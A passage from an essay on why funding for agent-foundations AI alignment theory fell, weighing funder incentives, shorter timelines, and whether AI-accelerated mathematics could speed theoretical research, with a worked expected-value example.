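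**Experiments are easier to judge than conceptual work.** A grantmaker can ask whether an experiment worked and whether another team got the same result. Judging a new definition of agency takes long argument, often with the few people who already like the idea. This was just as true in 2020, so it can't explain the shift by itself, but it matters more when a funder has very few grantmakers, as Open Philanthropy did in 2024.

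It may also explain which theorists got money in 2026. Coefficient approved the grants for Jacob Tsimerman's institute and for Resolution within weeks of the first conversations, and both had leaders with distinguished records. I suspect Coefficient partly relied on those records instead of judging the theory, which would disadvantage lesser-known people with equally good ideas.

Concern about reputation certainly caused some cuts, because Moskovitz, the donor behind Good Ventures, gave it as a reason for the fund's withdrawal in 2024. It probably had little effect on agent foundations, because Open Philanthropy seems to have turned down most of that work on its merits, and Moskovitz later helped to fund it through SFF.

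Disappointing results may also have caused the shift. MIRI's leaders lost hope in their own research, which would have made funders cautious. But this explanation is hard to separate from timelines, because a team that seems likely to need 30 years is disappointing if AI is ten years away and may be acceptable if it is 60 years away. MIRI complained that the work was too slow for the time left, so both the pace and the deadline mattered.

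Coefficient Giving also had more money to give. Its total giving grew by more than half in 2025, and the amount it directed from donors other than Good Ventures more than doubled, according to its annual letter. Its biosecurity grants rose from $30 million in 2024 to more than $150 million in the first part of 2026, nearly as steep a rise as in AI safety. *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* links Coefficient's recent growth to wealth from AI companies. That wealth is also tied to forecasts, since investors value those companies highly because they expect a lot from AI.

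According to the same post, Coefficient halved its funding bar in 2026, from 2,000 times a fixed benchmark to 1,000 times. The lower bar could help theory projects even if nobody at Coefficient had changed their mind about theory, because those that had just missed the old bar would now pass.

### How much should shorter timelines cut theory?

A hypothetical example shows how large the effect of timelines could be. A funder divides its budget between a conceptual programme that needs ten years and a collection of other safety work, in proportion to each one's expected value. The conceptual programme is useful only if it finishes before transformative AI arrives.

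At first, the funder thinks there is a 70% chance of having ten years. It values the programme at 30 points and the other work at 70, so the programme gets 30% of the money. The programme must be worth about 43 points if it finishes, because 70% of 43 is 30. The funder then shortens its timelines, and the chance of having ten years falls to 30%. The programme is now worth 30% of 43, or about 13 points. The other work is still worth 70, so the programme's share falls to 13 out of 83, or 16%.

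| Case | Chance of enough time | Value of theory | Value of other work | Theory's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long timelines, ten-year programme | 70% | 30 | 70 | 30% |
| Short timelines, ten-year programme | 30% | 13 | 70 | 16% |
| The same, with other work worth half as much again | 30% | 13 | 105 | 11% |
| AI help cuts the programme to three years | 80% | 34 | 70 | 33% |
| The same, with even shorter timelines | 40% | 17 | 70 | 20% |

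The funder cuts theory's share roughly in half. Even if short timelines make the other work more urgent and raise its value by half, theory still gets 11%.

Agent foundations' share of actual staff fell by a similar amount, though no single funder decides where people work. In McAleese's 2025 table, it fell from 4.4% of technical staff in 2022 to 1.3% in 2025, a drop of about 70%. Using my estimate of 12 people in both years, it fell by only about a third, from 3.1% to 2.0%. Shorter timelines alone could explain a fall anywhere in that range, but so could a combination of the other causes.

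A funder with a fixed bar would behave differently. Suppose a theory project would do 4,000 times as much good per dollar as the benchmark if it finished in time. With a 70% chance of finishing it scores 2,800, and with a 30% chance it scores 1,200. A funder with a bar of 2,000 would fully fund the project in the first case and reject it in the second, while a funder with a bar of 1,000 would fully fund it in both. Large funders probably work more like this. Under such a rule, a moderate change in timelines can end a grant completely, and a funder can reject a project it still considers quite valuable.

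The drop from 70% to 30% isn't extreme compared with real forecasts. Karnofsky's 2021 estimate implied a nearly 90% chance of having 15 more years. By January 2026, Lifland gave only about a 50% chance of having nine.

### Can AI do the theory faster?

The example so far assumes that the programme always takes ten years, but the AI progress that shortens timelines could also speed up the research. If AI shortened the programme to three years, and the funder thought there was an 80% chance of having that long, theory would be worth 34 points and get 33% of the budget, slightly more than it had at first.

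AI's mathematical results in 2026 make this much more plausible than it was a year earlier. In September, AI appears to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, a short list of famous open questions, and by October it had solved hundreds of other open problems. Its score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% in September. Todd points out that in December 2024 the median AI researcher expected a result like the Millennium Prize one in about 2054. Todd had given it a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

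Even experts had disagreed widely about whether AI would solve a Millennium problem by 2040. In a 2025 survey cited in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a quarter of them gave this an 81% chance, while another quarter gave it only 30%. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, recalls that sceptical computer scientists once said it would be time to panic when AI solved such a problem. A funder who turned down mathematical work in 2024 as too slow was therefore relying on an estimate of its speed that is now badly out of date.

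The main reply is that alignment theory needs the right definitions, and choosing them may be much harder to automate than proving theorems. Millennium problems are stated precisely enough that everyone agrees what would count as a solution, but there is no agreed definition of an aligned AI system. AI could check the proof of the earlier theorem about competent agents in seconds, but this wouldn't show whether the theorem's definitions of a world and of competence were good choices.

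If AI speeds up proofs but not the search for definitions, it can save only the time spent on proofs. If four of the programme's ten years go to finding definitions and six to proving things about them, instant proofs would still leave four years of work, or eight if definitions take eight of the ten years. In either case, finishing in three years would require AI to help find definitions too.

Evidence on whether it can is mixed. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied more than half a million messages from 1,819 scientists who used ChatGPT. When developing a specific research question, the scientists usually supplied the idea and asked the AI to refine or evaluate it. This fits the reply, but it could reflect habit, or that scientists enjoy choosing their own questions, as much as the AI's limits. And when they were looking for a new direction, they often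 asked the AI to suggest one.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* mentions early results from P-Zero Research that point the other way. In these results, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans in "research taste", the ability to choose promising research. But P-Zero's tasks had answers that people could verify, which most alignment theory lacks. Todd had also expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights, but in mathematics the gap turned out to be small. It could be small in alignment theory too, although it would take longer to find out.

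AI help may also come too late, because a system good enough to choose the definitions may arrive only shortly before the systems the theory is meant to make safe, or may be one of them. Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. On those numbers, the chance of having three years is well below 80%. If that chance were 40%, theory's share in the example would be 20%, more than the 16% without AI help but less than the original 30%.

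Faster proofs can still help with the definitions indirectly. Theorists often discover that a definition is bad by finding an absurd consequence, which may take a person months. If AI can find it in an afternoon, a theorist can discard many more bad definitions in a year. The theorist would still have to recognise a good one, and a definition that passes every mathematical test may not describe any real AI system.
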